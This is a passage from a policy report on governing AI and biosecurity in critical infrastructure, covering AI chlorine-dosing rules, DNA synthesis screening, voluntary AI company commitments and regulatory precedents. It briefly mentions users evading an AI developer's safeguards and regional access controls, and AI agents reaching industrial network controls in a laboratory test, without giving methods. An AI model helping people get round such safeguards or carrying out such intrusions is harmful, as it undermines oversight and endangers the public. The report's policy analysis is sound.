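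Systems built into products such as industrial machinery have until August 2, 2028 to comply, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* by datalawgy. A supplier might therefore have different deadlines for the same model, depending on whether it sells the model separately or inside a regulated machine.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless someone later changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A town-owned utility may count as a public authority, but a private water company that installed the same model in November 2027 might never have to make it comply. This gives suppliers a reason to sell before the duties begin. Because water equipment often runs for decades, the exemption could last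 a long time.

### Montana's act and the ordinary water rules

Montana has one of the few American state laws on this subject. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing, but it also requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that wholly or partly controls an infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. A plan written under federal requirements also meets this requirement.

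This gives the voluntary NIST framework a little legal weight. The utility has to consider a framework but doesn't have to follow all of it, and it writes the policy after deploying the system. In the dosing example, the most valuable work happens earlier, during testing and contracting. The act also doesn't set technical limits for the model.

Ordinary drinking-water law applies to any American utility of this kind, whether a person, a simple controller or a neural network chooses the chlorine dose. If a plant treats river water, the chlorine residual in the water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. The annual average may not exceed 4 mg/L. A utility of this size must measure the residual continuously and tell the state by the end of the next business day if it falls below the minimum. States also require certified operators.

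In the example with the broken sensor, the plant with a limit on its controller stayed just above the 0.2 mg/L minimum on an ordinary day. After the storm it would have fallen below the minimum, and the utility would have had four hours to correct the problem before breaking the rule. Because the rule applies to the water, regulators don't have to understand the model to enforce it. But they find out about a bad dose only after it happens, and an annual average of 4 mg/L could hide a few hours of very bad dosing.

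Federal law also requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks from computers and automation, and to prepare an emergency plan. An AI dosing system would belong in that assessment. European utilities have similar duties. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, a water company large enough to be covered must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. In the United States, electricity and pipelines have their own, stricter cybersecurity rules.

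### A system that only advises

CISA and its partners consider it less risky if the model only recommends a dose and an operator decides whether to use it. They suggest handling the recommendations through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes.

The classification becomes much less clear in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts some listed systems that don't pose a significant risk, for example because they only prepare for a decision without materially influencing it, but a recommended dose is meant to influence the decision. A bad recommendation may do no harm if the operator has an independent chlorine reading and often overrules the model, but it will do about as much harm as direct control if the operator has copied the model's number every day for two years. The supplier has to classify the product before it knows which kind of operator will use it.

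Montana's law is easier to avoid if a model only gives advice, since the model then arguably doesn't control anything. The drinking-water limits still apply. A utility could check whether its operators are using their own judgment by counting how often they depart from the model's advice, and by having them choose the dose without it on some days, which would also keep them in practice.

### A general-purpose model inside the product

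The supplier might also build its product on another company's large language model, which could read the plant's data, explain the trend to the operator and propose a dose. The utility would then depend on a developer it has no contract with.

The most practical problem is that the AI company may replace the model after the utility has spent, say, six months testing the product, and the test results would then describe a system no longer in use. The utility can ask its supplier to keep the tested version, or at least to announce changes early enough for a new test. The component list that CISA recommends would show that the product contains a language model, which the utility might not otherwise know.

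The model may also become unavailable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The reasons were unrelated to drinking water, but a similar order could disable a dosing product that relied on the suspended model. The old controller would be useful in that case too.

European law is fairly clear about who is responsible. The company that sells the dosing product under its own name is the provider and has to meet Articles 9 to 15, even if it didn't train the model. The model's developer has to give that company documentation. But if the utility itself sets up an ordinary AI assistant to work on dosing, which one engineer could do in an afternoon, the utility can become the provider and take on all those duties.

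### A utility with no AI staff

Most of the guidance is written for organisations with more staff than a small town has. CISA and its partners recommend involving AI experts, cybersecurity teams and senior leaders, and regularly having specialists try to break the system. Braham, the Minnesota town whose water pump stopped during the July attacks, has about 1,700 people. It is too small to be covered by the federal duty to assess risks every five years, and its operators could hardly do what CISA recommends alongside their other work.

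Some help is available. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the principles on to water utilities the day after they came out. Sheh and Stanley want the NIST profile to offer practical steps for people at any level of AI expertise, and to account for limited resources and old equipment. The executive order mentions local utilities by name. But utilities still need an engineer to use the guidance and software.

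European law suits a small utility better in this respect, because the supplier does the risk assessment, the documentation and most of the testing. The supplier can spread the cost over all its customers. The utility still needs someone competent to supervise the system, and it would have to trust the supplier's assessment of its own product.

For a utility with one or two operators, the most useful advice in the principles may be to consider whether an established technology would work instead of AI. If the utility still wants AI, it could choose a system that only advises, keep fixed limits in the existing controller and install an independent chlorine meter. None of these measures requires anyone to understand how the model works. Several small utilities could also share the cost of one set of tests, but each would still have to check the model against its own water.

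### What Carnegie and the OT Cyber Coalition propose

Two recent proposals aim to change the conditions in which utilities make these decisions. Pendleton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment want AI in infrastructure to meet established standards and practices for resilience, the ability to keep a service running or restore it quickly when part of it fails. They draw on past experience of introducing new technology into critical systems, and address their recommendations to federal and state governments as well as companies. They think the current surge of investment in AI is large enough to cover the extra cost, but that this opportunity won't last.

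The water utility could act early by keeping the old controller when the new system arrives, which costs much less than buying another and training a new team five years later. It is more doubtful that investment in AI can pay for this, since most of that money goes to AI companies and data centres, and a town's water customers would normally pay for its spare controller.

The OT Cyber Coalition's November 2026 report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, the use of AI to defend industrial systems, and resilience during a disruption. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy. This would be a change of emphasis from the June order, which is mostly about finding software flaws and giving defenders early access to powerful models.

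For a small utility, the basic security measures probably come first, because careful testing of the model is little help if the dosing controller still has a default password. AI-based defences would be harder for it to use, since someone has to respond to their alarms. Resilience measures would help after an attack, a storm or a model error, and staff could switch to manual dosing without first knowing which had happened.

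## How have voluntary standards performed in these sectors?

The companies that make DNA to order have the longest record of voluntary standards in biotechnology. They started to organise partly because they feared a badly written law. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition arguably also covered the harmless virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and Epstein and colleagues report that DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could be a serious felony. Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

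In 2009 the gene synthesis industry argued over two screening standards. One required an expert to examine suspicious matches. The other, preferred by two of the largest manufacturers, was an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that the two companies would keep updating. It was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies dropped it within months. That November they and three other suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included expert review. In this case, at least, competition did not push the industry to the cheapest standard.

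### The consortium's protocol and its reach

Under the protocol, members compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public sequence databases. An expert reviews the matches, and the company then accepts the order, refuses it or investigates the customer further. Members keep screening records for at least eight years, compared with the three requested in the 2024 federal framework. The third version of the protocol, from September 2024, also bars members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers that don't identify the final users.

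It is less clear how much of the market follows these rules. IGSC's 2009 founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the five members' share of worldwide capacity at about 80%. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) gives about the same share for a consortium of 36 companies. The share is unlikely to have stayed the same while membership grew sevenfold and the industry changed, so the figure is probably a rough estimate that people have repeated. AEI cites experts who think that 20% of orders go unscreened, which may be the same estimate subtracted from 100%.

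The consortium's share of companies is much smaller than its share of the market. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. Even if all 36 consortium members sell gene-length DNA, they make up only about 18% of those suppliers. Some non-members screen too, but nobody seems to know how many. Market share measures how many ordinary orders go through members, but the number of companies matters more to someone looking for a supplier that doesn't screen.

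### Do suppliers stop suspicious orders?

The consortium tests companies when they apply to join, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium doesn't require retesting. A member could therefore let its screening decline for years without losing its membership.

For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) invited 56 suppliers and related organisations to interviews about their practices, and 18 took part. All but three were IGSC members or the consortium itself. Practices varied widely, and only seven regularly or randomly evaluated their own screening. Some of the others thought automation made this unnecessary. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious customer to the police, although reporting had been part of the protocol since 2009. The organisations that agreed to an interview were probably more careful than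 those that declined, so practices across the industry may well have been worse.

In January 2025, EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* reported that suppliers still had no way to measure how well their screening systems performed, although NIST had by then developed a test set for them.

In the best-known outside test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT found that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, a controlled pathogen. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members, and at least ten of those must have agreed, since only two companies refused. The test covered the screening practices of October 2023, according to *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

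The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This objection is serious because a supplier is supposed to let a legitimate virologist buy DNA that it would refuse to a stranger, so the test can't show what would have happened to a stranger. But it does show that a well-known university's name can help an order pass screening, which is a problem if the person using the name is dishonest.

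Later evidence mostly supports the MIT team's conclusion, though outsiders can't check much of it. Staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, writing for IFP, helped with one unpublished test and reviewed evidence from two others. They write that all three found screening across the industry inadequate against a determined buyer. They also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their co-working office, and nobody asked them any questions. A short fragment is not a virus, and many suppliers at the time didn't screen short pieces, so this is better evidence of the standard's limits than of companies breaking it.

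The 2024 federal framework, which relied on suppliers' own declarations, was a partial test of whether a funding condition would improve screening. IFP reports that the framework increased screening in the United States and abroad, and that at least one German supplier bought better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But some companies that had declared compliance still screened poorly when tested. The purchasing requirement took effect on April 26, 2025, and President Trump ordered its replacement nine days later, so there was little time to observe its effects.

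No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, but this is weak evidence about whether screening works, because such attacks would be rare even without it. If the annual chance of an attack has been constant since scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, 24 years without one are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as about 12%. They are also consistent with a chance so close to zero that screening is unnecessary.

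Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) explains that in most countries the main way to punish a careless DNA supplier is through export controls, which more than 50 countries have. These controls apply when a company ships dangerous DNA abroad without a licence, but not when it sells to a dangerous customer in its own country.

### Design tools and the 2024 commitments

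Developers of biological design tools have no equivalent of the IGSC protocol. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 375 biological AI models and reported in January 2025 that only 3%, or about 11 models, had any safeguards.

The figure sounds worse than it is, because many of these tools probably don't need safeguards. Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal, for instance, anyone could download tools in the lowest risk level. It would be more useful to know how many of the dangerous tools have safeguards. RAND's index comes closer to measuring this, and its results aren't encouraging either, since most of the tools of highest concern were fully open source.

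Some developers at least discuss biosecurity risk in public. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of such statements. For AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, evaluated the model for possible misuse and put it on a server that requires users to log in. Other entries can be much less detailed, because the repository also includes statements that merely acknowledge the risk. The repository can't show how common good practice is, but it gives developers examples to copy when writing their own statements.

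The most prominent collective promise came from a group of protein designers, who published a set of community values and commitments in March 2024. More than 170 scientists eventually signed it. Their commitments included buying DNA only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening, helping to improve that screening, and raising concerns about dangerous research.

There appears to be no public record of how many signers kept these promises. The commitments included no inspections or penalties. The one about buying DNA was hard to carry out well because a scientist could check whether a supplier belonged to the IGSC, but not whether its screening worked, which the suppliers themselves couldn't measure. The signers also didn't promise to restrict access to their tools, so a laboratory could keep every commitment and still publish a model that anyone could download.

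A later federal policy, NSTM-6, will make the promise about suppliers a funding condition for many of the American signers. Some of them wanted this. David Baker, whose laboratory created RFdiffusion and who was a leading figure in the 2024 initiative, signed the June 2026 letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also signed it.

### What AI developers promised and what they did

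The leading AI companies have published much more about their safety practices than most protein designers have. For example, OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Checking whether companies follow such frameworks is much harder. The broadest attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden White House in 2023. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven of the 16 got no points for protecting their models' weights from theft. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also have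 scored zero, so the study is better evidence of how open companies are than of how secure they are.

Voluntary promises are easier to check when they have deadlines. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation. Both companies eventually published, so the promises probably had some effect, but the public lacked the documents when they would have been most useful.

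A company can also change its framework. OpenAI's April 2025 version stated that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a business with competitors, but it means that how strict a careful company's standard is can depend on what its least careful competitor does.

For biology, the most relevant evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report on users who got around its safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, some of them also evaded the controls that block people in certain regions from using the models. The report shows that the safeguards in a published framework can fail against real users with a practical reason to get past them, though it isn't evidence of an attempted attack.

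The report can also count in Anthropic's favour, because the company noticed the evasion and told the public, which a company with weaker monitoring couldn't have done. If people compare developers by the number of incidents they report, those that monitor most closely will look worst. A fair comparison would also have to include the number of evasions each company missed, which requires someone outside the company to test the safeguards.

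The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, includes outside checks. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

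The auditors will start before there is a common standard to audit against, but this needn't matter much, because they could spend January learning how each company works. It will matter more who writes the minimum standards, whether the auditors may publish a bad result, and whether they return after the first visit. The IGSC's experience suggests that testing members only once, when they join, isn't enough.

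### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

Infrastructure has a longer history of voluntary rules that later became binding. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed enough. A software fault had silenced its control room alarms, so operators didn't understand what was happening. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force estimated that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

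The investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the industry's voluntary reliability rules. The task force's first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, and Congress did so in 2005. The first 83 binding standards took effect in June 2007. The maximum fine started at $1 million per violation per day and is now more than $1.5 million. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

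It is hard to measure how much safer this made the grid. The United States hasn't had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but such blackouts were always rare. Two affected at least 30 million people between 1965 and 2007, or one every 21 years. At that rate, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in the 19 and a half years since, even if the binding standards had achieved nothing. The standards also didn't prevent a blackout in September 2011 that left 2.7 million customers in the Southwest and Mexico without power.

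In February 2011, power plants in Texas froze and failed. Federal and industry investigators recommended that plants prepare for winter, but preparation remained voluntary. Ten years later many plants froze again, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Binding federal standards for cold weather followed in April 2023. Federal reviewers found that plants performed much better in the cold spell of January 2025. That weather was less severe than in 2021, and Texas had also introduced its own mandatory rules, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the federal standards. Still, ten years of voluntary advice achieved very little, and the binding rules probably helped.

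The cost is also uncertain. Electricity customers pay more than $200 million a year to fund the body that drafts and enforces the standards, along with its regional partners. Utilities also spend their own money on compliance, but there seems to be no reliable national total. The requirements also keep expanding. In June 2025 the federal regulator approved a standard that requires utilities to monitor activity inside their most important control networks, with the first deadlines in 2028. A fast attack could come before then. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI agents got from the edge of a network to its controls in 16 minutes.

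### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

Pipeline operators went from voluntary to binding cybersecurity rules much faster. In May 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's office network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. As a precaution, the company shut down its pipeline, which normally carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. The shutdown lasted about five days, and filling stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, part of which the government later recovered.

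The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had published voluntary security guidelines for pipelines for about a decade before the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, but it had few people to promote them. Congress's auditors found that its pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014 and had only about six in 2018. Before the attack, Colonial put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. Its chief executive blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

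Three weeks after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, TSA ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents and look for gaps in their security. A second directive in July required specific protections. Companies complained that some of these didn't suit industrial equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let operators propose how to meet them. An operator that violated a directive could face fines of roughly $12,000 a day at 2021 rates, which is small for a large pipeline company.

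Nobody appears to have measured and published how TSA's directives have affected safety. No American pipeline has had a comparable shutdown since 2021, but none had before then either. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would also cover railways and some bus companies, and estimated its cost at about $2 billion over ten years. The rule does not appear to be final, so the requirements still rest on temporary directives that TSA has to keep renewing.

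The attack also led the federal pipeline safety regulator to propose in 2022 that Colonial be fined almost $1 million under a binding rule that had existed well before the attack. The main reason was that Colonial had not prepared properly to restart and run the pipeline by hand. Making a standard binding doesn't ensure that companies follow it, especially if regulators seldom check the relevant part.

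### The withdrawn rule for water systems

The federal government tried to take a similar step for water systems and failed. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. It presented this as an interpretation of existing rules, not a new rule. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, with support from two water industry associations. They argued that the agency had skipped the normal procedure for making rules, and the associations added that inspectors weren't cybersecurity experts. An appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

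About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device still had its default password. Staff switched to manual operation and nobody lost water. An inspection might have found the password, but the requirement was only seven months old when it ended, and inspectors might not have reached Aliquippa by November. The withdrawal probably mattered more for later attacks. In July 2026, almost three years later, many of the controllers that attackers reached had default passwords or none.

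One part of water cybersecurity was already mandatory, as larger systems had to assess their risks and prepare an emergency plan. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating these requirements. The agency may have chosen to inspect systems it suspected, so the national rate could be lower. Even so, compliance was poor for a law that mainly requires utilities to write two documents and lets them judge their own risks. The EPA has since offered free assessments and advice, so most practical measures are still voluntary for American water systems.

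### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

The rules on dangerous pathogens are the closest precedent for controls on biological tools. Before 2001, American laboratories had to register to ship certain pathogens to each other, but could often keep them without telling the government. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill.

Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register if they possessed pathogens or toxins on a federal list. The FBI checks the people who work with these agents, and inspectors visit the laboratories. Someone who keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years, and the law originally set civil fines for institutions of up to $500,000 per violation. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report an infection with *Brucella* bacteria and other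 exposures.

The new rules might not have prevented the attack that prompted them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist authorised to work with anthrax. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he might well have met the registration requirements and passed a criminal record check. In 2012 the government added stricter checks on people working with the most dangerous agents.

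We also have no good measure of the rules' effect on accidents. In the late 2010s registered laboratories reported around 200 possible exposures or releases a year, but nobody had collected comparable figures before the rules, so we can't tell whether 200 is an improvement. Registered laboratories have also made serious mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon found that an army facility in Utah had for years been sending nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax that it believed was dead.

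*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws, with a common unregulated bacterium as a control. The number of papers and authors on both pathogens rose after 2002, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But scientists left the field faster than those studying the control bacterium, and US research funding per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold.

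Not all of that increase came from the rules. The government put a great deal of new money into biodefence after 2001, some of it for secure laboratories and for new teams that needed years to produce results. This sudden increase in funding would probably have raised the cost per paper even without background checks, so two- to fivefold is better read as an upper estimate of the rules' effect on productivity. The agencies have since tried to reduce the burden a little, and in January 2025 they removed several *Brucella* species from the list.

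### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The precedents differ a great deal in how many organisations the government had to reach.

| Sector | Event | Binding rules | Organisations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2003 blackout | From June 2007 | More than 1,000 |
| Pipelines | 2021 Colonial attack | From May 2021 | About 100 critical operators |
| Pathogens | 2001 anthrax letters | From 2003 | Fewer than 250 laboratories in recent years |
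| Water | No single event | Inspection rule withdrawn in 2023 | About 50,000 community systems |

The government has managed to impose and enforce rules where it could list the organisations and visit them. It could do the same with frontier AI developers, of which there are perhaps a dozen, and with the roughly 200 DNA suppliers, although many of those are abroad. Biological design tools are more like water systems. There are more than a thousand of them, many made by small teams without compliance staff. Models are also harder to track than the samples in a pathogen laboratory, because they can be copied to thousands of computers before an inspector asks about them.

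The electricity case is encouraging for people who want to make voluntary AI standards law, but the grid had an advantage that AI lacks. Engineers had been developing reliability rules since the 1960s, and there was broad agreement that utilities should keep trees away from power lines, so Congress mostly had to add penalties. There is still no accepted test of whether a biological design tool is too dangerous to release, so a law would have no standard to enforce. An agency that sets detailed requirements in a hurry may have to revise them, as TSA did when it rewrote its second pipeline directive a year later. The rewrite wasn't a disaster, though, and operators had at least some protections in the meantime.

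Slow rulemaking is also a problem for AI. Binding standards came four years after the 2003 blackout, and the cold-weather rules came twelve years after the first Texas freeze. While power plants still freeze in much the same way as they did twelve years ago, the AI models of 2026 have little in common with those of 2014. An AI rule that took as long to write could easily regulate a technology that nobody uses any more.

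All of these cases also started with something going wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of voluntary standards. People write histories of rules that failed before a blackout, but rarely of rules that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for instance, American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, which many people credit with real improvements. But it works alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and its members know that an accident at one plant could put them all out of business. DNA suppliers have a similar shared interest in avoiding a disaster, but they don't yet have such a regulator.

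## Should the standards be voluntary or binding?

Few people think that every AI standard in these sectors should be binding on everyone, or that none should be binding. Several DNA companies that already screen orders voluntarily now want a law requiring it. The Trump administration has made screening a condition of research funding, but prefers to give AI developers and infrastructure operators more freedom. The arguments for and against binding standards are much the same in each sector, but their strength varies greatly between a DNA supplier, a university laboratory and a water utility.

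### The case for voluntary practice

Technology companies and the administration make this case most often. Computer Weekly reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members include Alphabet, has called on the White House to cut burdensome rules on AI and incident reporting. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants to be sure incident reporting "makes sense to industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

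One argument for voluntary standards is that companies understand the technology better than officials do. Microsoft's researchers used AI-designed proteins to find weaknesses in screening software, and most of the developers fixed them before the study came out, though no law required them to.

But writing a standard takes other kinds of knowledge too. As an FBI agent, Edward You worked on the voluntary 2010 guidance for DNA suppliers. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the group had to work out what people were ordering and with what intent, but had more expertise on the first question and did much less on the second. He would now invite people who understand logistics and how vendors deal with customers. Regulators can also use companies' knowledge in a binding rule, for instance by requiring suppliers to catch a certain share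 of test orders and letting them choose the software.

Supporters of voluntary standards also point out that an agency can revise guidance in months, while Congress may take years to amend a law. But the health department did not replace its 2010 DNA guidance until 2023. Hopkins warns that rules based on lists of dangerous sequences may quickly become obsolete as AI tools improve, and prefers standards that test what screening software can detect. That is a good reason to keep lists out of a law, but a weaker reason not to have one, because a law can leave the technical details to an agency and set a deadline for reviewing them.

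A third worry is that fixed rules protect large companies from small competitors. Suppose compliance costs every DNA supplier a flat $200,000 a year for staff, audits and paperwork. That is 20 cents an order for a company with a million orders a year, but $20 an order for one with 10,000, which could be its entire profit. Hopkins answers that small suppliers can hire outside screening firms instead of building their own systems, and so pay mostly by the order. Free software also helps. But some flat costs would remain, so a good rule would require fewer audits of very small suppliers.

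Finally, work may move abroad. This matters least for utilities, which can't move, and matters little for DNA suppliers if the rule covers everyone who sells to American customers. Hopkins estimates that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. A supplier that moved to Europe might not escape penalties for long, since the proposed EU Biotech Act includes fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue.

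The argument is much stronger for biological design tools. A research group in another country can publish an open-weight model that Americans download the same day, regardless of what American law requires of American developers. Hopkins also warns that screening mandates without proven ways to measure performance could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value". Design tools still lack an accepted safety test.

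### The case for binding rules

Biosecurity groups, some academics and leading DNA suppliers argue for binding rules because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. If a DNA supplier is worth $20 million and one careless sale contributes to a $10 billion outbreak, its owners can lose at most 0.2% of the outbreak's cost. They therefore have too little reason to spend money on preventing it.

The usual reply is that companies also want to protect their reputation. AEI argues that DNA suppliers know their long-term success depends on public trust, and that an incident could bring overly restrictive regulation. This is probably true of the largest companies, but a small, little-known supplier has less to lose, and it benefits from the industry's good name whether it screens or not.

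Regulation can harm outsiders too. The Belfer Center warns that excessive rules could slow biomedical research, which would delay treatments for patients. This is one reason Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030. So the size of the harm to outsiders doesn't determine how strict a rule should be.

Supporters of binding rules also argue that one supplier with weak screening can undermine the screening done by the rest. This can happen even if every supplier screens. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that companies have drawn up their own lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer can try several companies in the hope that one won't flag the order. Even a voluntary common standard would help with this, but it would do nothing about companies that don't screen at all.

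Many DNA providers may not screen their orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) draws on a map of more than 700 DNA providers worldwide, compared with the 200 or so that sell gene-length DNA. Only a small fraction of the 700 have screening that an outsider can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it.

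An American or European mandate wouldn't bind many of these providers, because they are in countries where those laws don't apply. Zakaria and colleagues find that many providers in poorer countries lack screening rules because their governments haven't yet taken up the subject, and that often nobody opposes such rules. Free software and technical help might therefore achieve more there than the threat of penalties. A mandate would still stop domestic buyers who can't easily import DNA without attracting attention.

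### Two suppliers and a $4 check

The remaining argument for binding rules is that careless companies undercut careful ones. Suppose two suppliers each sell 1,000 orders at a margin of $20, and screening costs $4 an order. If only one screens, it loses 300 orders to the other, perhaps because the other delivers faster and asks customers no questions.

| What a supplier earns | Its rival screens | Its rival skips screening |
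|---|---|---|
| If it screens | 1,000 × $16 = $16,000 | 700 × $16 = $11,200 |
| If it skips screening | 1,300 × $20 = $26,000 | 1,000 × $20 = $20,000 |

Skipping screening earns a supplier $10,000 more if its rival screens and $8,800 more if its rival also skips, so two suppliers that care only about profit will both skip.

The two suppliers together earn $40,000 if neither screens and only $32,000 if both do, so purely selfish suppliers would prefer no rule. But a supplier that is going to screen anyway, out of conscience or to protect its name, is better off with a mandate. It earns $16,000 with one, compared with $11,200 without one if its rival doesn't screen.

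The public case for the mandate therefore depends on the harm that screening prevents, not on profits. If both suppliers screen, it costs them $8,000, or $4 an order. At that price, screening breaks even if it prevents one attack that would do $1 billion of damage for every 250 million orders. Nobody knows whether it prevents that many, but the threshold is very low. If screening cost $400 an order, it would have to prevent a hundred times as many attacks.

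Most of the benefit may also come from the last supplier to join. Suppose there are two suppliers and neither screens. Getting the first to screen costs $2,800, but a buyer it turns away can go to the other. Getting the second to screen costs another $5,200 and closes that route. In this case, a voluntary standard that persuades half the market could achieve much less than half of the benefit.

A mandate also needs enforcement. If a supplier gains $10,000 by cheating while its rival obeys, and inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must be more than $100,000 for cheating to lose money on average.

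Careful companies may do better in real markets than in the example. AEI observes that the American suppliers that lead on safety also have the largest market shares, which would be surprising if screening generally drove customers away. In the example, though, skipping screening pays even if no customers switch suppliers, because it saves $4 on every order. It stops paying only if the supplier loses more than 200 of its 1,000 orders as a result. Most buyers can't tell how well a supplier screens, so without a public test or certificate, few are likely to leave one that skips it.

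### The June 2026 letter

On June 3, 2026, more than 120 people published an open letter asking American legislators to make screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names the main organisers as the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, two Washington think tanks.

FAI's published list of signers includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies and biosecurity officials from past administrations also signed. Another signer is Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known sceptic of exaggerated claims about AI.

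The signers want DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check, including one assembled from pieces that look harmless separately. They asked Congress to act in the current session and suggested that states consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Legislators in New York and California have introduced bills to set such requirements.

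The letter describes the evidence on present biosecurity threats from AI as "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. This partly explains how Kapoor and the heads of the AI companies could sign the same text.

AI companies also have a more selfish reason to like the proposal, because other people would pay for it. In the two-supplier example, the DNA companies or their customers pay the $4. An AI company pays nothing directly, yet it benefits if a DNA supplier stops someone its own safeguards missed. The letter contains no requests of AI developers, and a screening law might also ease the pressure on Congress to regulate models.

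A self-interested signer can still be right, and some of the companies that would bear the cost also signed. AI companies also accept some duties themselves, as Anthropic's policy framework shows. Better evidence of their motives would be whether they support independent testing of their models before release, which they would have to pay for and which might delay a product.

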